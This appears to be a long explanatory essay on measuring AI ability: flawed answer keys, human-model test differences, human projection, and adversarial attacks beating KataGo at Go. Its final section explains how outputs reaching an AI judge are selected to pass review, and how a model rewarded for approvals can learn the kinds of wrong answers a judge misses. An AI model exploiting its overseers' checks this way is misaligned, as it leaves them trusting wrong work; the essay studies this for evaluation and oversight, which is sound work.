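Errors in the answer key limit what the test can show. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that is always right scores 95%, while one that repeats the key's mistakes can score 100%. The problem grows as models improve. A model that is right 60% of the time loses most of its points to its own mistakes, but one that is right 99% of the time loses about one point to its own mistakes and five to the key's.

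Audits of hard benchmarks have found models marked wrong because of faults in the benchmark. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of photographs that image-recognition models often get wrong. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the errors recorded for the five most accurate models were on images that the audit had flagged as mislabelled. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent mistakes on three physics benchmarks. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grading and four to the model.

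The same audit covered the physics section of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. Correcting the evaluation raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79% and Anthropic's Fable 5 from 47% to 76%. An earlier correction of the whole exam, *HLE-Verified* (2026), raised eight models' scores by an average of 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions.

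Wrong answer keys can also inflate a model's score. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical model of test answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer in the key or no objectively right answer, compared with 3% of the others. Land also tested reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One agreed with the key's wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test. The SuperGLUE systems may have had a similar advantage over people, because they could learn the answer key's quirks from training examples.

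When a model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the researchers took these back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in all of these cases.

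No model solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution involved some play on the terms of the question.

By the definition used here, 49 out of 50 is not a superhuman result, because no group of people took the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. One of them needed about a day to adapt a calculation from a paper he had co-written. The specialists' errors suggest that Astra may be more accurate than they are, but the comparison is unfair because the specialists were writing questions and model answers, and might have checked their work more carefully if they had known that someone would count their mistakes. The result does show that Astra can do such calculations very reliably, and across more fields than any one physicist could master.

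The rechecking could still have missed some errors. If the researchers went back to the specialists only when Astra disagreed with the key, any mistake Astra shared with a specialist would have been marked correct. Shared mistakes are unlikely with long numerical answers, unless both used the same faulty method. The specialists also had to recognise the better solution. In a field where experts can't do that, the model's better answer would still have been marked wrong.

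### Winning without an answer key

Some tests avoid the ceiling because no expert has to know the right answer. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines researchers in 1970 who rate chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked well for decades, but by the late 1990s the best programs were winning games with moves that grandmasters would have marked down.

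Chess avoids this problem because the rules decide who wins, even when both players are programs. A grandmaster who loses every game might not be able to tell a slightly better program from a vastly better one, but a tournament between the two programs would show the difference. This method works only when the winner doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If two models argue about a medical treatment and a doctor picks the winner, the comparison is limited by the doctor's own judgment.

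In mathematics, checking a proof can replace comparison with a human score. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that uses fixed rules to test whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, and it doesn't need to know in advance how to prove the theorem. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. OpenAI published a formal proof with its announcement. The problem had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so the comparison is with every mathematician who had tried it, rather than with a few paid volunteers. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is much easier than finding the proof.

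Outside games and mathematics, the best evidence often comes from what happens later. Manheim gives the example of a model that detects a cancer no radiologist can see on the scan. If radiologists wrote the answer key, the detection counts as a false alarm and lowers the model's score. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the model was right, but someone has to go back and check. Later outcomes can show that a model is better than every expert, and they matter to patients.

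It is also slow, and it covers only what people allow the system to do. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, as Manheim notes, but they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. The difficulty is greater for medical treatment. If a model recommends a drug that doctors believe to be harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and there will be no outcome to show who was right. A randomised trial could settle the matter, but an ethics committee may reject a trial of a treatment that experts consider dangerous.

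### Answers that people can check

Anyone can check that 8,051 equals 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers. The result is just as certain whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guesser or a liar. When people can check an output, they need to trust the check but hardly need to trust the judgment that produced the output.

How far this goes depends on the quality of the check. Suppose that a share r of a model's answers are right, and that the check passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass,

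share right = r / (r + (1 − r) × f)

If a model is right once in a hundred attempts and the check never passes a wrong answer, every answer that passes is right, and the model's low accuracy only means that right answers take longer to find. If the check passes one wrong answer in a thousand, 91% of the passing answers are right. If it passes one wrong answer in twenty, only 17% are. With that same weak check, 99% of the passing answers would be right if the model were right 90% of the time. The weaker the check, the more the user has to rely on the model. A model that can try many answers against a weak check may also learn which wrong ones get through.

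A check also covers only part of what people want to know. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. A program that passes its tests may fail on inputs nobody thought to test. The answers in *TheoPhysEval* are "verifiable" in the sense that a specialist had already worked them out. A physicist who brings Astra a new calculation has no such answer to compare with the model's. She can try special cases where she knows the result, or repeat the work by another method. If neither is practical, she has to rely on the model's record, and its score of 49 out of 50 is then useful evidence.

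Some outputs of AI oversight are easier for a person to check than others. When a monitoring model reports deception in a transcript, it can quote the suspicious passage for a person to read and judge. To confirm a report that the transcript contains no deception, someone would have to read the whole transcript and be at least as good as the monitor at noticing what is wrong.

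## Why can a test that works for people mislead about a model?

When nobody can check a model's answers on a new job, its users have to judge it by its record on other tasks. Employers judge people the same way. A bank that hires a mathematics graduate will probably never ask her to prove a theorem, but it expects her to learn its accounts quickly if she did well in her exams.

### Why exams work for people

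That expectation is reasonable because human abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and cultures. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single combined score typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's results on a set of tests. High scorers also tend to do better at work. Psychologists still argue about whether the correlation comes from one general ability or from many abilities that overlap and help each other develop, but an employer can use the scores to predict success without knowing which explanation is right.

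People also find roughly the same tasks hard. Someone who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly add two fractions, so an examiner doesn't need to test fractions. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this way of thinking the Ability Model, in which success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

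These two regularities let a two-hour exam stand in for a whole subject, but they depend on how people learn, and a model may not share them. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) compared an early ChatGPT with students on a physics test about graphs of motion. ChatGPT and the students had similar results on six of the seven topics but often very different results on individual questions. ChatGPT got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Fewer questions were that easy or that hard for the students.

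### The same score with a different ability

Suppose a law firm wants assistants who can find faulty clauses in contracts, and it tests applicants with a written exam on contract law. The numbers below are invented, including those for true ability, which a real firm could not see.

| Share of faulty clauses the applicant would find | Exam score if a person | Exam score if a model |
|---|---|---|
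| 40% | 50 | 85 |
| 60% | 70 | 90 |
| 80% | 90 | 95 |

The people learned the law partly by working on contracts, so their knowledge and skill grew together. The models read the textbooks in training, and even the weakest model knows most of the rules. A model that scores 85 finds 40% of the faulty clauses, while a person who scores 70 finds 60%. If the firm interpreted the model's score the way it interprets a person's, it would expect the model to find 75%.

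Psychologists often write the relation between a score and an ability as

score = a + b × ability + error

where a is the score of someone with no ability at all, b is the number of points that each extra point of ability adds, and the error covers luck and anything else. In the example, a is 10 and b is 1 for people, while a is 75 and b is 0.25 for models. Measurement invariance is the property of a test whose scores mean the same thing in different groups of test-takers. It requires that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, so a, b and the pattern of errors must all match. The law exam fails this requirement. It also separates models poorly, because a difference of 20 points in ability changes a model's score by only 5 points, and a few lucky guesses could hide that. Luck aside, it still puts the models in the right order.

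Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's until researchers have checked for invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way for both. The clearest failures so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Such a model can still get a normal-looking result. If it answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the scorer reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are also often close to 3.

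Tests of ability can also measure different things in people and models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three psychological tests, including one that asks for the missing piece of a pattern. People get about 81% right when the pattern consists of shapes, but nine people given a text version, made of letters and other characters, averaged 43%. Models generally did better with text than with images. GPT-5 scored 54% on the text version, higher than the human average, so a reader who saw only that result might credit it with superhuman abstract reasoning.

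In another of the tests, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes known to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A low score on this test therefore suggests forgetfulness in a person and trouble using images in a model. The human groups were tiny and the models date from 2025, but these differences are too large to be due to chance alone.

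### How a benchmark can miss its target

A benchmark can mislead even if nobody compares models with people, because it may not measure the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the 445 papers they reviewed offered any evidence of their benchmarks' construct validity.

A model can score well on a test by using a shortcut that people wouldn't use. Melanie Mitchell's essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), which disputes the *Nature* headline in its title, describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs. It had learned to look for a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours were more likely to include one. An examiner of medical students could ignore the rulers, since hardly any student would think of using them, but anyone who tests a model has to look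 for clues that no person would notice.

A model may also recall the answers to a test if it saw the questions in training. Bean and colleagues note that scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell significantly when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a subtler sign from SWE-bench, which asks models to repair bugs in real software. Researchers gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they remembered the code. Unpublished questions, such as the physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved, are a good defence.

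A benchmark may also sample an ability too narrowly. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's AIME score would not predict its results with larger numbers. A teenager who does well on AIME can also multiply large numbers, given paper and time, so the omission matters little when people take the exam. In Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, 12% drew all their questions from readily available data, and another 27% drew some of them that way.

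An unbalanced sample can distort a broad benchmark too. MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all the questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on law, but Sühr and colleagues call it absurd to say that this would increase the model's general intelligence.

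### Separating ability from the test

Researchers can look for the ability behind a score by comparing many tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should correlate, and more strongly than either set of scores does with results on a history quiz. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a statistical method on this idea. He applied it to 4,395 publicly available models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as spotting sarcasm, counting objects and following players who swap positions.

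He began by correcting the scores for guessing. On a yes/no task a model can get 50% by chance, so a score of 55% means little. Scores also bunch together as they approach 100%. If s is the score and c is the score expected from guessing, the core of the correction is

adjusted score = log((s − c) / (1 − s))

Next, he treated each adjusted score as the product of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to the task:

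adjusted score = weights × abilities + task error

The software chooses the weights that best reproduce the correlations among the 19 tasks. If confusing instructions lowered some models' scores on one task, the other tasks would not show the same pattern, so the drop would be counted as task error instead of lowering the estimates of ability.

Kearns then added each model's size, the number of adjustable values in its network. Larger models do better on almost everything, so an apparent ability might mostly reflect size. In his method, size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores. Finally, he hid one task at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict results on the hidden task.

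A conventional analysis, without the correction or the information about size, had produced one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The full method produced three main abilities, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. One was strongest on simple counting and reading from tables, and another on sarcasm and common sense. The third, found mostly in the largest models, was strongest on tasks that require tracking changes over several steps. Kearns concluded that the dominant ability had only been a stand-in for model size.

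His own figures leave room for doubt. When he corrected the scores but left out size, he got nearly the same three abilities, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the correction seems mostly responsible for the result. Size also explained more of the variation in one of the new abilities (55%) than in the supposed stand-in they replaced (47%).

The predictions aren't decisive either. On the hidden tasks, the method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a leading alternative. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error of 3.56, so results on the other tasks contained a lot of information that size did not.

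Even a factor that closely followed size could reflect a real ability. Schooling makes people better at many things, and the abilities they gain are real. Sühr and colleagues similarly worry that benchmark scores may correlate because they all reflect how much computing power went into training, which may or may not be the same as intelligence. For a firm choosing between two models, what the factor is called matters less than whether the model with the better scores will also do better at the firm's work.

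### Strong correlations and uneven abilities

There is good evidence that models that do well on some tests often do well on others. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and found that a single combined score accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than the 40–60% typical of people. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor in the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. If abilities correlate this strongly across models, a high general score carries information about untested tasks.

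The 90% figure is probably inflated, because it comes partly from comparing older models, which did badly on everything, with newer ones. Krakauer also compared models of similar age, using four of the benchmarks. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 64% for four models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to establish a decline, but specialised training could plausibly cause one.

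A more basic limit is that correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on questions about text and 10, 20 and 30 on the same questions about pictures, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is far worse with pictures. A buyer can infer from a strong general factor which model is likely to be better, but all the models may share a weakness that few people have. The invented law exam likewise ranked the models correctly but misled the firm about how they compared with people.

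When researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition tests with new photographs, the models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking, but add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, so a model's lead over a group of people on one task may not carry over to the next.

Margondai and colleagues review how uneven models' abilities have been, a pattern often called the "jagged frontier". When specialists wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. In the same period, whether agents or human experts did better on a benchmark of AI research tasks depended on how much time they had. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both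 had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

Such lists of weaknesses go out of date quickly. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple. AI agents have since closed much of that gap. But closing the gap on one task is weak evidence about the gaps that remain on others, and models may have weaknesses that no current benchmark covers.

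The law firm could test several models on real contracts to learn how models' exam scores relate to their performance on the job. It could then use the exam to judge a similar model. A model trained in a new way might not fit the pattern, so the firm would need to check again from time to time.

### Expecting models to fail like people

Few users have such a record, so they rely on their expectations. Dreyfuss and Raux studied these expectations with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. People who took the test online got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. ChatGPT did no better on the questions people found easy than on those they found hard.

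The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on particular questions, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. When the share of people who failed a question was 10 points higher, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants apparently knew that a chatbot differs from a person, since they gave human difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT, but the right weight was close to zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, as someone using the Ability Model would. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection.

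Projection can lead people to give an AI system too much work. In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI system to answer a question, and saw after each choice whether the one they chose had answered correctly. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. Participants then assigned 20 more questions, half of them easy. Giving the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI was the best plan and would get 72% right on average, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI.

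The researchers gave the AI a name and a chatty manner for about half of the participants, and 34% of this group delegated everything to it. They presented it to the others as a "black box", and 15% of that group delegated everything. The best plan was chosen by 55% of the first group and 73% of the second. The study had only 117 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that making a model seem human can make its strengths harder to learn.

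Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other saw equally useless but stranger answers. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install it, but advice on baby food would be a stranger mistake. Trust fell 75% further in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of that group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Afterwards, 1.3% of that group and 3.3% of the other actually used the chatbot, a difference of only about nine people.

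A strange mistake from a doctor would be a good reason to find another doctor. But most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, and the odd ones were poor evidence about the rest. The odd answers may be the safer kind of mistake, because a parent who asked about car seats will notice an answer about baby food.

People are selective about what they infer from a model's answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people kept their original estimate. A small language model that the researchers trained to predict these revisions put the chance of one at 46% after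 a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

The researchers then compared these predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 matched them worst, because people would have trusted it on too many questions it got wrong. The gap between GPT-4 and the best model was small in that case (0.379 versus 0.392). The test also used simulated beliefs, and the models are now old.

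Their main point doesn't depend on those numbers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who watches the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with all three kinds of math. If the questions are evenly split among them, it will be right two-thirds of the time. The first model, used only for arithmetic, will always be right. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it makes more mistakes in use because people wouldn't expect it to fail at single-variable calculus.

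### Learning from a model's record

People with experience with a task and with particular AI systems can do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. Over 24 matches, the players made 387 decisions about whether to let an agent act alone and 1,440 about whether to accept its answer. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers deliberately included material that is hard for AI.

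For some questions, any player or agent could buzz in while the moderator was still reading. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could not check an agent's answer before it counted, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. Agents were wrong on 29% of their buzzes and people on 20%. One agent, with 90% confidence, mistook a man in a colourful top hat for Willy Wonka. The answer was Christ, and the agent's team muted it at once.

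The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. Teams gained 79% of what they would have gained with perfect foresight, but 73% of their decisions to mute came too late and only 9% came at the best moment. The remaining team, made up of strong players, muted too readily and lost points that its agents would have won.

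On the other questions, the people agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. The people's first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time. Someone who always knew which agent to believe would have reached 78%. The teams reached 81%, because they could also keep their own answer or work out a new one.

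People were worse at resisting agreement. When they were wrong and one agent agreed with them, they rejected the other agent's correct answer about 60% of the time. The agents' confidence scores helped little, since teams that used them to revise an answer were right only 52% of the time. People also tended to trust explanations that quoted the question, but signs that the agent had understood the question were a better guide to whether its answer was right.

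Teams seemed to improve with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams' rate of choosing the right one rose from 27% to 88% over the rounds. Each round had its own theme, so part of the rise may have come about because later disagreements were easier. The teams started with no benchmark scores and knew the agents only by nicknames, but they could see how often each one was right on the kind of question they needed it to answer.

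## Can a system beat every expert and still fail badly?

A system's past record is a good guide to how it will handle new cases that resemble the old ones, but it can be a very poor guide when someone picks the new cases to make the system fail. The best-studied example is the game of Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. KataGo, a free program from 2019, learned by playing against itself and later beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

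KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move. A 2023 version needed about 64 visits to play better than any person.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

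The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while some of its hopeless stones were still in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but the computer rules counted them. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

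They then trained another attacker against the corrected program. It led KataGo to build a large loop of stones and then captured the loop. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

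The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker, so no single Elo rating can describe its strength. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. In a discussion of the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250, yet this researcher, a self-described weak amateur, could beat the attacker.

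People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the team's published game records. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

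Ordinary use was a poor way to find KataGo's rare failures. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

### Three defences and what came after

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where a loop attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

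*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions with this defence and tried two others. The first alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second used a different type of network. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between nearby points, so the network might have trouble recognising a large loop as a whole. A vision transformer can connect distant parts of the board directly, so the team trained one from scratch until it played about as well as the best humans.

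New attackers beat all three defences often enough to matter. In these results, the defending programs used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker | Attacker's training, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from loop positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training and the attacker's total includes its predecessor's training. The additional training needed to beat the transformer used less computing than training the transformer did. This result is weaker evidence about superhuman systems than the other two, since the transformer was only around top human level.

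The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the hardened program lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used the same number of visits. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become safe if researchers could find a large enough variety of attacks with less computing.

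*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed network cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But Tseng's defences also worked well against old attacks, so the harder test is an attacker trained against the new network. KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. Stronger play in ordinary games doesn't show how they handle loops.

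A match in July 2026 showed how strong KataGo was in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He planned to avoid fights and keep his early lead, and commentators had thought that one win would be a success. Shin needed these advantages to win by ordinary play, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win by exploiting the loop.

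### Is a concept missing?

Any beginner can learn to see that a loop of stones is in danger. KataGo's failure could mean that it lacks this concept, or that another factor, such as too little search, keeps it from applying it.

Wu's explanation suggests that the network lacks a concept. To judge whether a group is safe, a player has to count the empty points next to it. Wu suggested in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network does this by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can travel all the way round. The network may then count the same points twice, so that a group with three empty points left could appear to have six. A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted. Training put little pressure on the network to learn such a method, because large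 vulnerable loops occur, by Wu's estimate, in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Experiments support part of this account. When Wu edited positions to break the loop but kept the other group surrounded, the misjudgments disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that changing one stone to break a loop sharply altered activity in a few parts of one layer, and that training against the attack altered the same parts in a similar way. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. The vision transformer's failure later showed that convolutions can't be the whole cause, but it doesn't contradict his point about rare training examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face positions that neither copy would create.

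The evidence for an auxiliary factor comes mainly from search. If the network has learned enough but the program lacks time, more visits should lower the loop attacker's success rate. The rate did fall, from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. But even with an hour of computing for each move, the program lost most of its games to a player that amateurs can beat. By the rule Firestone proposed for machines, removing the suspected obstacle, lack of time, should have helped much more.

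Other weaknesses fit the second explanation better. The passing trick depended on an unusual scoring rule, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones because it overlooks a rule against repeating earlier positions. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study, Wu reported that the network's predictions did not change when he changed this rule. The network therefore seems not to know how the rule applies here, but search can often make up for this because the mistake shows up within two or three moves. Whether KataGo has the competence depends on whether "KataGo" means the network alone or the network with plenty of search.

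The best explanation for KataGo's failures with loops is that it learned a narrower skill than its results suggested. It can judge the safety of almost every group that comes up in normal play, so a person who watched only normal games would naturally conclude that it understood group safety in general. Wu noted in 2024 that its skill in ordinary fights does not carry over well to the huge variety of fights involving loops. Training it on some loops fixes those cases, but it still fails on others, even though the differences hardly matter to a human player.

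In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It was very poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right, in the positions where a warning would have been useful.

### Average-case, worst-case and adversarial reliability

Suppose a system has an error rate e(x) on each kind of case x, and that p(x) is the share of cases of that kind in ordinary use. Then

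average-case error = sum of p(x) × e(x)

worst-case error = the largest e(x)

Average-case reliability is how well a system can be expected to do on typical work. Worst-case reliability is how well it does on the kind of case it handles worst, however rare. Adversarial reliability is how well it does when an opponent with limited time, knowledge and computing power chooses the cases. The opponent replaces p(x), the usual mix of cases, with a mix full of whatever cases it can find that the system gets wrong.

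A benchmark score estimates the average error on the benchmark's mix of cases. If one Go game in a thousand contained a dangerous loop and KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A test of 1,000 ordinary games would have a 37% chance of containing no such loop. Yet the attacker produced one in almost every game. A perfect score on 1,000 randomly chosen cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on such cases is below about 0.3%.

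Game theorists measure worst-case weakness as exploitability:

exploitability = the best opponent's average payoff − its average payoff against perfect play

Someone who always plays rock has a perfect record in a league where everyone else always plays scissors, but loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, that opponent averages 1 point against this player and would average 0 against perfect play. The player's exploitability is therefore 1, the maximum. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle players like this one, and calculates exploitability exactly for games where that is feasible. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to calculate it exactly. Training an attacker against a program can establish a minimum for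 the program's exploitability, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough.

The choice of opponents can change results even without a hidden trick. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) evaluated programs for a card game over 1.33 million games. Training more often against fixed outside opponents produced the best results against four outside opponents, including two language models, but some of the weakest against the other trained programs. Training against varied opponents can make a program harder to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs that trained in two-player settings, some of them against leagues of opponents, were mostly harder to exploit than one that trained alone. But a program trained to exploit them eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

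### Why overseers rarely face average cases

The outputs seen by a judge that oversees AI have usually been selected to pass its review. During training, a model rewarded for each approval will produce more of whatever the judge approves, including mistakes the judge misses. A developer may also generate a hundred answers and keep the one the judge grades highest. Both can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

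Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each bad answer, and a model makes n independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve. The chance that at least one bad answer gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If a model cannot solve a problem and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, the chance that at least one answer passes is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300, assuming the judge's errors are independent. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% for 100 attempts but is 63% again for 1,000. Every answer that passes is wrong, however accurate the judge is on average, because the model cannot produce a correct one.

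Real attempts are seldom independent, which can lower or raise the chance that a bad answer gets through. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, submitting that answer again achieves nothing. But a model that learns from each verdict can do much better than chance. Suppose the judge accepts every bad answer that uses one style of argument and rejects all the others, and that 1% of bad answers use that style. A model that writes bad answers at random gets 1% of them through. If training leads it to use that style every time, all of them get through, although the judge has not changed. The Go attackers improved in this way against a fixed opponent, going from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game.

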